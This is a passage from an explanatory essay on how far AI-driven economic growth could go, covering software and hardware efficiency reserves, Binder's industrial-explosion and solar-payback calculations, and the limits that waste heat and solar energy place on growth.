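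With 10²⁷ in place of 10²⁹, the gap between AI training and human learning shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three. The software range becomes 7 to 13 orders, with a midpoint of 10, and the grand total falls from 32 to 30. This still assumes, as Forethought does, that GPT-6's thinking is as useful per operation as a human expert's. If that is right, better software has already used up two of the twelve orders. If a model that good would need a larger training run, the gap is wider than three. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this in their August 2025 paper by considering the first AI able to replace all the researchers at an AI company. They guessed that training it would take 10²⁸ operations, give or take two orders, which left 6 to 16 orders of software improvement.

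### How quickly software is improving

Measurements of recent progress show that large efficiency gains are possible, though estimates of the speed vary. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold improvement each year. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running openly available models, where competition leaves less room for inflated prices. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found a similar improvement of about 3× a year.

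Newer estimates are higher. In February 2026 Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gave a best guess of 10× a year for progress in training software, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* based its estimate on models that matched an earlier model's ability with less compute than any before them. Many of these models learned partly from the output of larger ones, so some of the saving reflects compute already used for the larger models. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how fast software could improve on the best existing model.

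Gundlach and colleagues also tested where the gains come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations it was 26 times as efficient. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that number is uncertain because the extension goes at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the trend does hold, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from running a few good ideas on bigger computers. Software gains would then depend on hardware, and would slow if the supply of computing power stopped growing.

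| Estimated improvement per year | Years to use up 12 orders |
|---|---|
| 2.2× (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, large training runs) | 34 |
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 25 |
| 10× (Epoch AI, best guess) | 12 |
| 60× (MIRI) | 7 |

Hardware capacity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. That growth comes from both better chips and more of them, so it combines the second and third lines of Forethought's estimate. At that pace, their 11 orders of magnitude would last 28 years.

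### From orders of magnitude to years

If economic output rose exactly in step with effective compute, the reserves would last as follows.

| Reserve | Orders of magnitude | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 1,400 | 105 |
| Software and chips | 18 | 2,100 | 160 |
| With Earth's solar energy | 23 | 2,700 | 200 |
| With the Sun's whole output | 32 | 3,700 | 280 |

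The correction for GPT-6 takes about 230 years off each figure in the 2% column and 18 years off each in the 30% column. Even if Forethought had overestimated the total by a factor of a million, 26 orders of magnitude would remain, enough for 3,000 years of growth at 2%. This is the best argument on the efficiency side because its conclusion holds even if the estimate is very wrong. It is also consistent with the arithmetic about atoms, since Forethought's whole list covers little more than a third of the 86 orders of magnitude that 10,000 years of 2% growth would require.

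The 30% column matters more if AI makes growth much faster, as many of the people who estimate these reserves expect. Davidson and Houlden describe their 6 to 16 orders of magnitude as 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They give a 60% chance that AI doing its own research would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. But Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such a burst would last beyond a single order of magnitude, and Ho thinks a shortage of computing power would probably hold it back.

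*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the theoretical top speed at a doubling of effective compute about every day. Its evidence that hardware could multiply that fast is that a well-fed fruit fly population can double its number of brains in about a day. At that rate, a reserve of twelve orders of magnitude, which would support 2% growth for 1,400 years, could in principle be gone in about 40 days. The paper presents this speed as conceivable, not as a forecast, and a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software as a chip can.

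### From computation to output

Both columns of the table assume that ten times the effective compute means ten times the output, but so far effective compute has grown much faster than output. Effective compute for training AI has risen about tenfold a year, while the world economy grew by 3.1% in 2025. At those rates, all 32 orders of magnitude would be used up in 32 years, and the economy would be 2.7 times as large. AI is still a small part of the economy, so this comparison understates the effect it could have later.

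Some of the gap arises because Forethought counts AI's growing share of electricity, which accounts for two of the five orders of magnitude in its third line. When a data centre outbids an aluminium smelter for power, the world gains computation but loses aluminium, and only the difference in value is growth. This shift is also limited, because once AI uses 30% of the supply, taking all the rest would only roughly triple its electricity use.

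The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a million times more effective compute would allow about 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and noticeably more capable. That is 4,000 times as much thinking, before counting its higher quality. Davidson and Houlden value the quality highly, estimating that doubling training efficiency is as useful as quadrupling the number of AI workers. If they are right, Forethought's orders of magnitude would add more work than the table suggests. But the estimate draws on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and nobody knows whether it would hold for even three or four orders of magnitude, let alone twelve.

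Adding more researchers also brings diminishing returns. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up software progress by only about 23%, partly because they duplicate work and partly because they must share computers for their experiments. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results could cap progress.

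The most serious objection is that computation cannot speed up some kinds of work. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the Baumol condition to an economy in which machines take over one task after another. Growth in such an economy depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve, however productive the other tasks become.

A simple case shows how tight the limit can be. Suppose that everything people buy takes a fixed mixture of two kinds of work, that computation speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor C, and that workers can move freely from one kind to the other. Then

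output compared with today = 1 ÷ (a ÷ C + 1 − a)

As C grows without limit, output approaches 1 ÷ (1 − a).

| Share of work that computation can speed up | Greatest possible rise in output | Equivalent years of 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 35 |
| 90% | 10× | 116 |
| 99% | 100× | 233 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000× | 700 |

The 18 orders of magnitude of software and chip efficiency could raise output by a similar amount only if computation could do all but about one part in 10¹⁸ of the work. If even one of today's eight billion people had to work as a midwife, the share that computation couldn't do would be far larger than that.

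Fixed mixtures are a strict assumption, since people can buy more of what has become cheap. In another standard model, people always spend the same share of their income on each kind of work. If half their spending goes to the kind that computation speeds up, an improvement of 18 orders of magnitude there would raise output by nine orders, enough for more than 1,000 years of growth at 2%. The same technology could therefore support growth for a generation or for a millennium, depending on how readily people replace one kind of product with another. The evidence on how readily they do so comes from ordinary price changes, mostly far smaller than a factor of ten, so it is a weak guide to what would happen if prices fell by 18 orders of magnitude.

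Proponents reply that the list of tasks beyond computation can shrink. A computer cannot dig copper, but it can design and control a robot that does. Davidson and colleagues describe a stage at which robots mine the materials, build and run the chip factories, and make more robots. Doubling the number of robots could then double the number they build, and better designs would make growth faster still. They estimate about an 80% chance that this process alone would eventually make progress accelerate, and a 90% chance if AI was also improving software and chips. Both figures leave out regulation and war. Scarce minerals could slow the process, but they argue that innovation has more than made up for shortages of raw materials in the past.

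Automated research could widen the list further. Many physical jobs are slow because nobody has found a better way to do them, and a large population of AI scientists might find one. This answers much of the objection from Aghion, Jones and Jones, since a good enough robot could do most of the work that computers cannot do today. It does not cover services that people want from other people, such as a live concert or a priest's blessing, and these could take a growing share of spending as everything else became cheap.

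The reply gives less support to the case for growth through efficiency. Robots would relieve a shortage of workers, but they need metal and power like any other machine, and electric motors are already close to their maximum efficiency. An economy that used robots to make a million times more physical goods would need far more energy, even if the robots' software were close to perfect.

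## The case for a fast climb to a ceiling set by energy

Some writers accept that an economy run by robots would need far more energy, but expect the robots to collect it within decades. They argue that once machines can build more machines without human help, growth will speed up until the economy uses all the energy that Earth can support, and then all the energy of the Sun. Growth will level off at roughly that point, with the economy spread across the solar system, and someone born before the climb began might live to see it finish.

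The researcher Carl Shulman set out an early version of this case in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Shulman argues that when a country's workforce doubles, its output at least doubles once people have built the extra factories and equipment. An economy with AGI could manufacture its workers, doubling their number perhaps every few months, until waste heat limited growth on Earth and industry moved into space.

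Capturing 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, a million watts could power 50,000 artificial minds per person. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy as reaches Earth.

Computing power has grown enormously for decades without speeding up the economy. Shulman attributes this to computers having done only a small share of the work. Each doubling of computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, and Shulman expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI takes over more tasks. The theory is therefore partly testable, because a fast climb becomes less likely if the fraction stays near a fifth while AI keeps improving.

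### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this kind of growth an industrial explosion. Their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion* divides it into three stages.

At first, AI would direct human workers, because capable AI could exist before there were many robots. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of American AI systems teaching German factory workers to make robots with the machines they already have. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. This gain happens only once, because human workers can't be manufactured as robots can.

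Robots then replace the people, and autonomous factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this equipment could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster as designs improved.

In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build products and copies of themselves with molecular precision. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that such machines could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. The main evidence is that some living things multiply even faster. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances, and no organism does everything an industrial economy needs.

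Growth could also speed up within each stage, because a larger economy can support more AI researchers. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y(0) ÷ (1 − k × Y(0) × t)

where Y is output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k × Y, so it rises in proportion to output and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months. The formula gives infinite output after two years, so it must fail somewhere. Forethought thinks it plausible that doubling times could fall to weeks, and expects growth to stop when technology reaches its ultimate limits.

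### An economy that manufactures its workers

Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made the most detailed estimates of how fast such an economy could grow. His series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), starts with an economy that reinvests everything it makes and needs no human labour. Its growth depends on how quickly its factories, machines and power plants can produce more of themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum rate.

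An imaginary economy with only one product shows how the method works. Suppose that making one unit uses up an amount *a* of the product, that replacing worn-out equipment takes another amount *d*, and that producing one unit a year requires a stock of equipment *k*. Whatever remains can go into new equipment, so the maximum growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

If *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, the economy has 0.4 units left over from each unit it makes, and g is 0.8 a year. Binder's growth rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, or about ten months.

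For the real calculation, Binder uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He solves the same problem for 398 industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest. In that mix, machinery makes up 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% in today's economy, and construction makes up 19.5%, compared with 4.7%.

The cost includes the robots and chips that replace people. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If it worked around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The table adds this cost and others one at a time, first for factories on wartime shifts and then for factories that run nonstop.

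| Costs included | Growth per year, wartime shifts | Doubling time | Growth per year, no downtime | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and chips | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Scarcer ores and costlier energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

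The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. These figures are optimistic for most factories today, which take one or two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Builders also commit materials gradually, so the average delay is only about half the construction time.

The last row depends on how much people choose to save. In the standard economic model that Binder uses, the chosen growth rate is (g − ρ) ÷ η, where ρ measures how much people discount the future and η how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Binder's figures fit a ρ of 10% a year and an η of 1.5. Competition could push saving higher. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

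In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an article for general readers, Binder says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change growth significantly. But in the series, when robots are ten times as expensive and each worker needs ten times as much computing, growth on wartime shifts falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Even the slower rate is more than ten times the world economy's current growth rate.

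Growth would start more slowly than this, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AGI arrived, and another two to double again.

All these rates measure physical output: steel, machines, buildings and energy. Binder does not convert them into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. Doubling physical output therefore would not necessarily double the value people get from it.

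### Why solar power slows the economy down

The fastest rates rely partly on fossil fuels. Binder calculates that building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. A fast-growing economy would probably have to electrify.

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates each industry's payback time. This is how long the industry's equipment takes to produce enough of the industry's own product to replace that equipment, counting what its suppliers use. An economy's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time of any essential industry.

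| Industry | Payback time with present energy sources | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

The figure of 1.15 is higher than most in the previous table because Binder now excludes offices and other equipment that only human workers need. It corresponds to a doubling time of seven months. With solar power, the doubling time is 17 months.

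A gas-fired power station uses most of its energy as fuel while it is running. A solar farm needs no fuel, but it requires nearly all its energy input before it delivers any electricity. The 19 months it takes to recover that energy hardly matter in a slow-growing economy, since panels last for decades, but they are a serious drawback in an economy that doubles every year. That delay alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the needs of other industries lower the limit to 0.48.

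### The energy payback bound

The 19-month payback belongs to solar farms designed for the present economy. Binder next works out how far better engineering could shorten it. If each panel costs an amount of energy E to make and delivers e a day, its energy payback time T is E ÷ e. A panel that costs 100 megajoules and delivers 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all the electricity goes into making more panels, the number of panels grows at the rate

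g = 1 ÷ T

The shortest doubling time is then T × ln 2, or about seven days for a ten-day payback. Even if everything else required no resources, an economy that relied on these panels could not sustain faster growth.

Using less material, or less energy to make each kilogram of it, would shorten the payback time. The gains from using less energy per kilogram are limited, because the laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Binder therefore looks for savings mainly in the amount of material.

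Ordinary solar panels need thick glass and heavy frames because they have to survive outdoors for about 25 years. Binder's panel has to last only one year, so it can be a thin plastic film that robots roll out and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Its two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick, are made of perovskites, a family of crystals. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron oxide into iron, supply power at night.

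For a system that sends its power 1,000 kilometres, the energy cost per watt of average output is:

- panels: 0.15 megajoules
- wires, pylons and converters: 0.57 megajoules
- batteries: 0.17 megajoules
- total: 0.90 megajoules, after rounding

Each watt therefore takes 900,000 seconds, or about ten days, to generate the 0.90 megajoules used to manufacture it. If manufacturers reached the thermodynamic minimum for every material, that time would fall to about three days.

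Nearly two-thirds of the energy goes into moving and converting electricity. Placing factories beside the panels would cut the payback time to about four days, while sending the power 3,000 kilometres would raise it to 28 days.

### Factories and delays

The ten-day figure covers the grid itself but leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and vehicles that make it. An old smelter has produced so much metal that the energy used to build it adds little per tonne, but in a fast-growing economy most smelters are new. With growth at rate g, the average age of equipment is 1 ÷ g, so the faster the growth, the less time the average piece of equipment has had to make up for the energy used to build it.

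Suppose a product takes energy E to make directly, on a machine that took energy C to build and makes n units a day. The energy cost per unit is then

E + (g × C ÷ n)

Binder adds up these costs for all 36 processes needed to build the grid. The total payback time becomes T + g × S, where T is the payback time without the factories and S measures how much energy the factories tie up. Growth at the maximum rate must satisfy

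g × (T + g × S) = 1

With T at 10.4 days and S at 154 days squared, g is about 0.054 a day, or 20 a year. Aluminium smelting contributes the most to S, largely because long power lines need so much aluminium.

Delays slow growth further. Energy spent L days before the grid starts working could have expanded other parts of the system in the meantime, so each unit spent counts as e^(gL) units, where g is the daily growth rate and e is about 2.718. Some delays are hard to avoid. A solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Binder also estimates that building a factory takes two to three weeks, and up to five for the hottest furnaces.

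| What the calculation includes (1,000 km, with batteries) | Maximum growth per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 35 | 7 days |
| Grid and processing delays | 29 | 9 days |
| Grid and factories | 20 | 13 days |
| Grid, factories and all construction delays | 16 | 16 days |

Moving materials between sites would add more time. Binder finds that the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across designs with and without batteries and long power lines, even if each link in the supply chain adds as much as twelve days. As a check, Binder repeats the calculation for today's factories, which need more equipment, and gets a doubling time of 32 days without delays.

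The exact numbers are uncertain, and Binder warns against taking them too seriously. Nobody yet makes the perovskite panels at the required scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would also run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times present world energy use, although seawater contains more iodine and other panel designs might avoid caesium.

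Binder's figures suggest that copper would run out when panels covered less than a third of the world's land, although he says it would become scarce only after they covered most of it. The design needs 884 million tonnes of copper for each petawatt (a thousand terawatts), so the 1,500 million tonnes of identified resources would be enough for about 1.7 petawatts. Further discoveries or greater use of aluminium could postpone the shortage.

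### Forty-four doublings

The Sun's whole output is about 1.9 × 10¹³ times present world energy use. The number of doublings needed to reach it is

ln(1.9 × 10¹³) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 44

About 13 doublings would bring energy use up to all the sunlight Earth intercepts. The other 31 would have to happen in space, mostly by building a Dyson swarm.

| Growth assumption | Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings |
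|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | about 1,500 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 117 years |
| Automated economy that reinvests half its output | 20 months | 74 years |
| Solar-powered economy that reinvests everything | 17 months | 64 years |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 44 years |
| Binder's fast solar grid | 16 days | 1.9 years |

The last row extends a limit for one industry on Earth to the whole solar system, so it is not a forecast. Waste heat would force builders to leave Earth well before the thirteenth doubling. Space has no night or weather, but they would have to mine and refine everything there with different machines.

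The climb would end suddenly. If energy use doubled every year, the economy would be using a thousandth of the Sun's output ten years before the limit, and an eighth three years before. At the limit, growth in energy use would have to fall from 100% a year to almost nothing, because reaching other stars takes years even at the speed of light.

For output to level off along with energy use, technology must mature at about the same time. The formula for research introduced earlier gives some reason to expect this. Suppose the number of AI researchers had doubled every year along with energy use, and then stopped growing. With the American estimate of 0.32 for the return to research, productivity would be rising by about 25% a year at that point. Productivity would then take 11 years to double, almost a century to double again, and nearly 850 years to double a third time.

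That calculation applies an estimate based on twentieth-century human researchers to an economy trillions of times larger. More efficient computers could also run more AI researchers on the same energy, which would prolong growth. The case for a fast climb is therefore stronger on when energy use would level off than on when output would.

### Goods that may be harder to copy than power plants

Cheap solar power would remove only one of the limits on growth. When Binder makes energy free in the input-output model but keeps present methods in every other industry, maximum growth rises only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year. That economy would double every five or six months, far more slowly than the solar grid, which doubles in 16 days. Reaching the Sun's output would take about 20 years at that rate.

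Growth limits calculated for single industries can be much too high for the whole economy. With present energy sources, the longest payback time in Binder's table would allow growth of 9 a year, but the whole economy can grow at only 1.15 a year. Each industry also needs buildings and equipment from the others, and those need equipment of their own. Binder's solar calculation includes the factories that build the grid, but the full supply chain for robots, vehicles and chips is much longer.

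Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but is less confident about these complex goods. Engineers would normally choose silicon carbide for the best power converters, but its crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles every few weeks, so Binder's solar design uses ordinary silicon, which makes the converter heavier. An advanced processor may have no such easy substitute.

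Forethought's essay points out that chipmaking depends on specialised steps spread across many countries, and that no country could make advanced chips alone without a large temporary loss of output. The essay originally considered it unlikely that factories would copy themselves every month soon after AGI. A later note says that doublings fast enough for one company to outgrow the world are more plausible than the essay assumed, because AI software might first improve in a rapid burst.

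Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The fixed-mixture formula from the discussion of efficiency gives the same limit. But 20-fold growth is only about four of the 44 doublings. Binder expects people to have automated the remaining tasks by then, which is a guess about technology that the input-output tables cannot support.

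### Whether a possible rate is a likely one

Vasco Grilo made a broader criticism when reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but that the analysis provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

The criticism is fair, because the tables show what a fully automated economy could do and Binder simply assumes full automation. Binder acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. If it does happen, the result is strong, because it needs no new scientific ideas and the economy doubles in about two years even after allowing for delays and consumption. Someone who expects AGI but only 3% growth has to explain why people would leave so much productive capacity unused.

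Regulation is one possible explanation. Governments could restrict robots, mines or power lines, as many cities already restrict housing. Binder expects such rules to slow growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed automated factories would soon become much richer and stronger than its rivals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman notes that builders in China and Dubai have put up whole cities very quickly, and he expects more places to permit construction when the rewards are larger.

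One permissive country is enough for this argument only if it can get everything its factories need. If advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries, those suppliers' governments could slow the build-out by withholding a few essential machines. Their control would weaken as the permissive country learned to make substitutes, so they might delay an industrial explosion by years without preventing it.

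People might also prefer to consume more and build less. In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests half its output still doubles every 20 months, and consumption doubles with it. A society that reinvested only enough to replace worn-out machines would not grow without better technology. Competition between countries makes that choice harder, but it is physically possible.

### How hard the technology would be to invent

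Even with full automation and permissive governments, someone would have to invent the machines. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho, writing for themselves rather than for Epoch AI, argue that hardly anyone has estimated how difficult this would be. They say forecasts of Dyson swarms within a few years of automated AI research assume both that AI will improve very quickly and that enough capable AIs could soon build almost anything. They find the rapid improvement plausible, but think the difficulty of particular technologies has been studied far too little.

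The proposed method has three steps. First, a researcher precisely defines a technology, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. The researcher then states what AI can do, including how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. Finally, the researcher estimates how much time or what resources those AIs would need to develop the technology.

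People have successfully worked out the engineering of machines before anyone could build them. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used the physics of rockets to show that liquid fuel could carry a craft into space, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communications satellites about 19 years before one existed. Denain and Ho admit that they chose successful examples, and that a list of failed predictions might look much worse.

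Nobody knows exactly what AI far beyond human ability could do, but Denain and Ho suggest first considering what a billion AIs could do if each matched top human experts. If they could develop a technology within a few years, smarter AIs could too. If not, the remaining disagreement would be about which further abilities AI would need.

Denain and Ho can name only one public engineering analysis with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's solar study. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances and then calculates how fast the finished system could copy itself, but doesn't estimate how long AI would take to make those advances. For the 31 doublings that would have to happen in space, Denain and Ho know of no public study that starts from a stated number of AIs and works out how long those AIs would need.

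## How much energy Earth and the Sun can supply

Earth has far more nuclear fuel than people could safely use, because waste heat limits how much energy they can use on Earth. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could power fusion reactors, to meet present demand for about 25 billion years.

### The waste-heat limit

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface radiates:

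power per square metre = σT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin (K), which are degrees Celsius counted from absolute zero, and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and settles at the temperature where it radiates the same amount. According to the law, this temperature is 255 K, or −18 °C. Greenhouse gases keep the surface about 33 K warmer, at 288 K.

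If people add heat of their own, Earth must warm until it radiates that heat too. As long as the atmosphere traps the same share of outgoing heat as it does now,

extra heat ÷ absorbed sunlight = (1 + ΔT ÷ 288)⁴ − 1

where ΔT is the warming. Human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts per square metre, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. That warms Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases from human activity trap almost 70 times as much heat, so waste heat hardly matters to the climate today. Here is what happens if it keeps growing.

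| Warming | Heat released, in watts | Multiple of present energy use | Years away at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 85 | 225 |
| 6 K (ecosystems may collapse) | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 520 | 315 |
| 12 K (too hot for people in most places) | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,100 | 355 |
| 42 K (the oceans start escaping into space) | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4,400 | 425 |
| 85 K (water boils) | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 11,000 | 470 |

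Boiling takes ten times as much heat as 12 K of warming, but at 2% growth it comes only 115 years later, so the choice of temperature limit makes little difference.

The real dates would probably be earlier, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts of heating per square metre. The formula gives just over 1 K of warming for that, whereas climate scientists expect about 3 K. An error of that size would make the calculated dates up to 55 years too late.

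Murphy uses the same law to calculate that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, Earth would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years. He uses this timetable to show how absurd the trend becomes. He expects energy use to peak much sooner, possibly within decades, once fossil fuel production stops growing.

*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) estimates that waste heat would warm Earth by 12 K by 2370 if energy use grew 2% a year. The paper updates a 1975 forecast by the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner, who assumed 7% growth, in line with Western economies at the time, and expected 1 K of warming by about 2050. Energy use has since grown by only about 2% a year, so 1 K of warming is now expected more than two centuries from now.

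Balbi and Lingam estimate that waste heat would make Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth, even if energy use grew by only 1% a year. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay this by about 230 years at that growth rate.

### Why sunlight heats Earth less than fusion does

Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy stored in matter, which adds to the heat Earth already absorbs from sunlight. Most of the light that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat later and elsewhere, so the total barely changes. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) therefore counts solar, wind and hydroelectric power as adding no heat.

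That is a little generous, because panels are darker than much of what they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's model, the extra heat is

Q = P × (A − Aₛ) ÷ (1 − Aₛ)

where P is the power the panels capture, A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (about 0.3) and Aₛ is the share that the panels reflect. Perfectly black panels add 30 watts of heat for every 100 they capture. Panels as reflective as their surroundings add none.

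The 30% figure assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into electricity. A black panel that converted 20% of the light would add 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, which is not much better than the 2.5 watts from a fusion plant with a 40% efficient turbine. Dark panels on bright desert would therefore lose much of solar power's advantage, while panels floating on dark ocean would keep it.

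Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that with fully efficient black panels, people could use about three times as much power before Earth warmed by 12 K. This would delay that warming from 2370 to 2430, and the panels would cover 40% of the planet.

Solar power on land would probably run out of room first. Existing solar farms average about 5.4 watts per square metre of ground, after allowing for night, clouds and gaps between panels. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) calculates that farms like these could have met the world's energy needs in 2022 from 2.4% of its land. Covering all the land would supply 40 times present energy use, and 2% annual growth in energy use would reach that level in about 185 years. The Do the Math blog post *Galactic-Scale Energy* gets nearly nine times as much energy from the same land by assuming 20% efficient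 panels with no gaps, which would allow about 110 more years of growth.

Satellites could collect sunlight in space and beam the power down. That would solve the shortage of land, but the energy would heat Earth just as energy from fusion would.

Hein and Rudelle translate these limits into economic output. Between 1960 and 2015, world GDP was roughly proportional to energy use to the power of 1.48, and they assume this relationship will hold for centuries. They also assume that growth stops once Earth is 7 K warmer than before industrialisation, with greenhouse gases accounting for 2 to 5 K of that. With only today's renewable sources, output could reach 1.3 to 14 times its 2017 level. With fusion or power from space, it could reach about 1,800 to 7,000 times, and 2% annual growth would take 380 to 450 years to get there.

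Shading Earth would allow more waste heat. Hein and Rudelle find that mirrors in space blocking 2% of sunlight could triple the maximum size of the economy in one of their scenarios, enough for about 55 more years of growth at 2% a year. Blocking all sunlight would stop plants from growing outdoors, but it would let people release as much heat as Earth now absorbs from the Sun, about 6,000 times present energy use. Energy use growing at 2% a year would reach that level in 440 years.

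People may never want that much energy. Kopparapu and colleagues cite research suggesting that human well-being stops improving at about 75 billion joules per person per year, which is close to today's world average. Solar farms on 8.9% of the land could supply a population of 30 billion at that level. If most future energy goes to people's homes, transport and food, demand could easily level off far below the heat limit. The estimate does not cover an economy that uses most of its energy for computers and robots.

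### Nachtrieb and Smith's dates

Nachtrieb and Smith argue that AI could bring the limits much closer by raising growth in energy demand to 15% a year. Their formula gives these dates:

| Limit | Years away at 2% growth | Years away at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | 455 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings Earth to boiling point | 500 | 67 |
| Fusion uses up the oceans' deuterium | 1,000 | 147 |
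| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 1,530 | 204 |

The boiling date does not account for the greenhouse effect, which would make it about 30 years earlier at 2% growth and less than five years earlier at 15%.

The growth rate is much more doubtful. Data centres' electricity use has recently grown by 15% a year, but in 2024 it was only 1.5% of the world's electricity use, or about a quarter of 1% of its energy use. At 15% growth, data centres would need 40 years to match the world's present energy use, so the oceans would boil in about 107 years instead of 67. Nachtrieb and Smith also run a simulation in which AI starts from its actual share and other demand grows by 2% a year. In that simulation, fusion continues until the deuterium runs out in about 2200, decades after the heat would have boiled the oceans.

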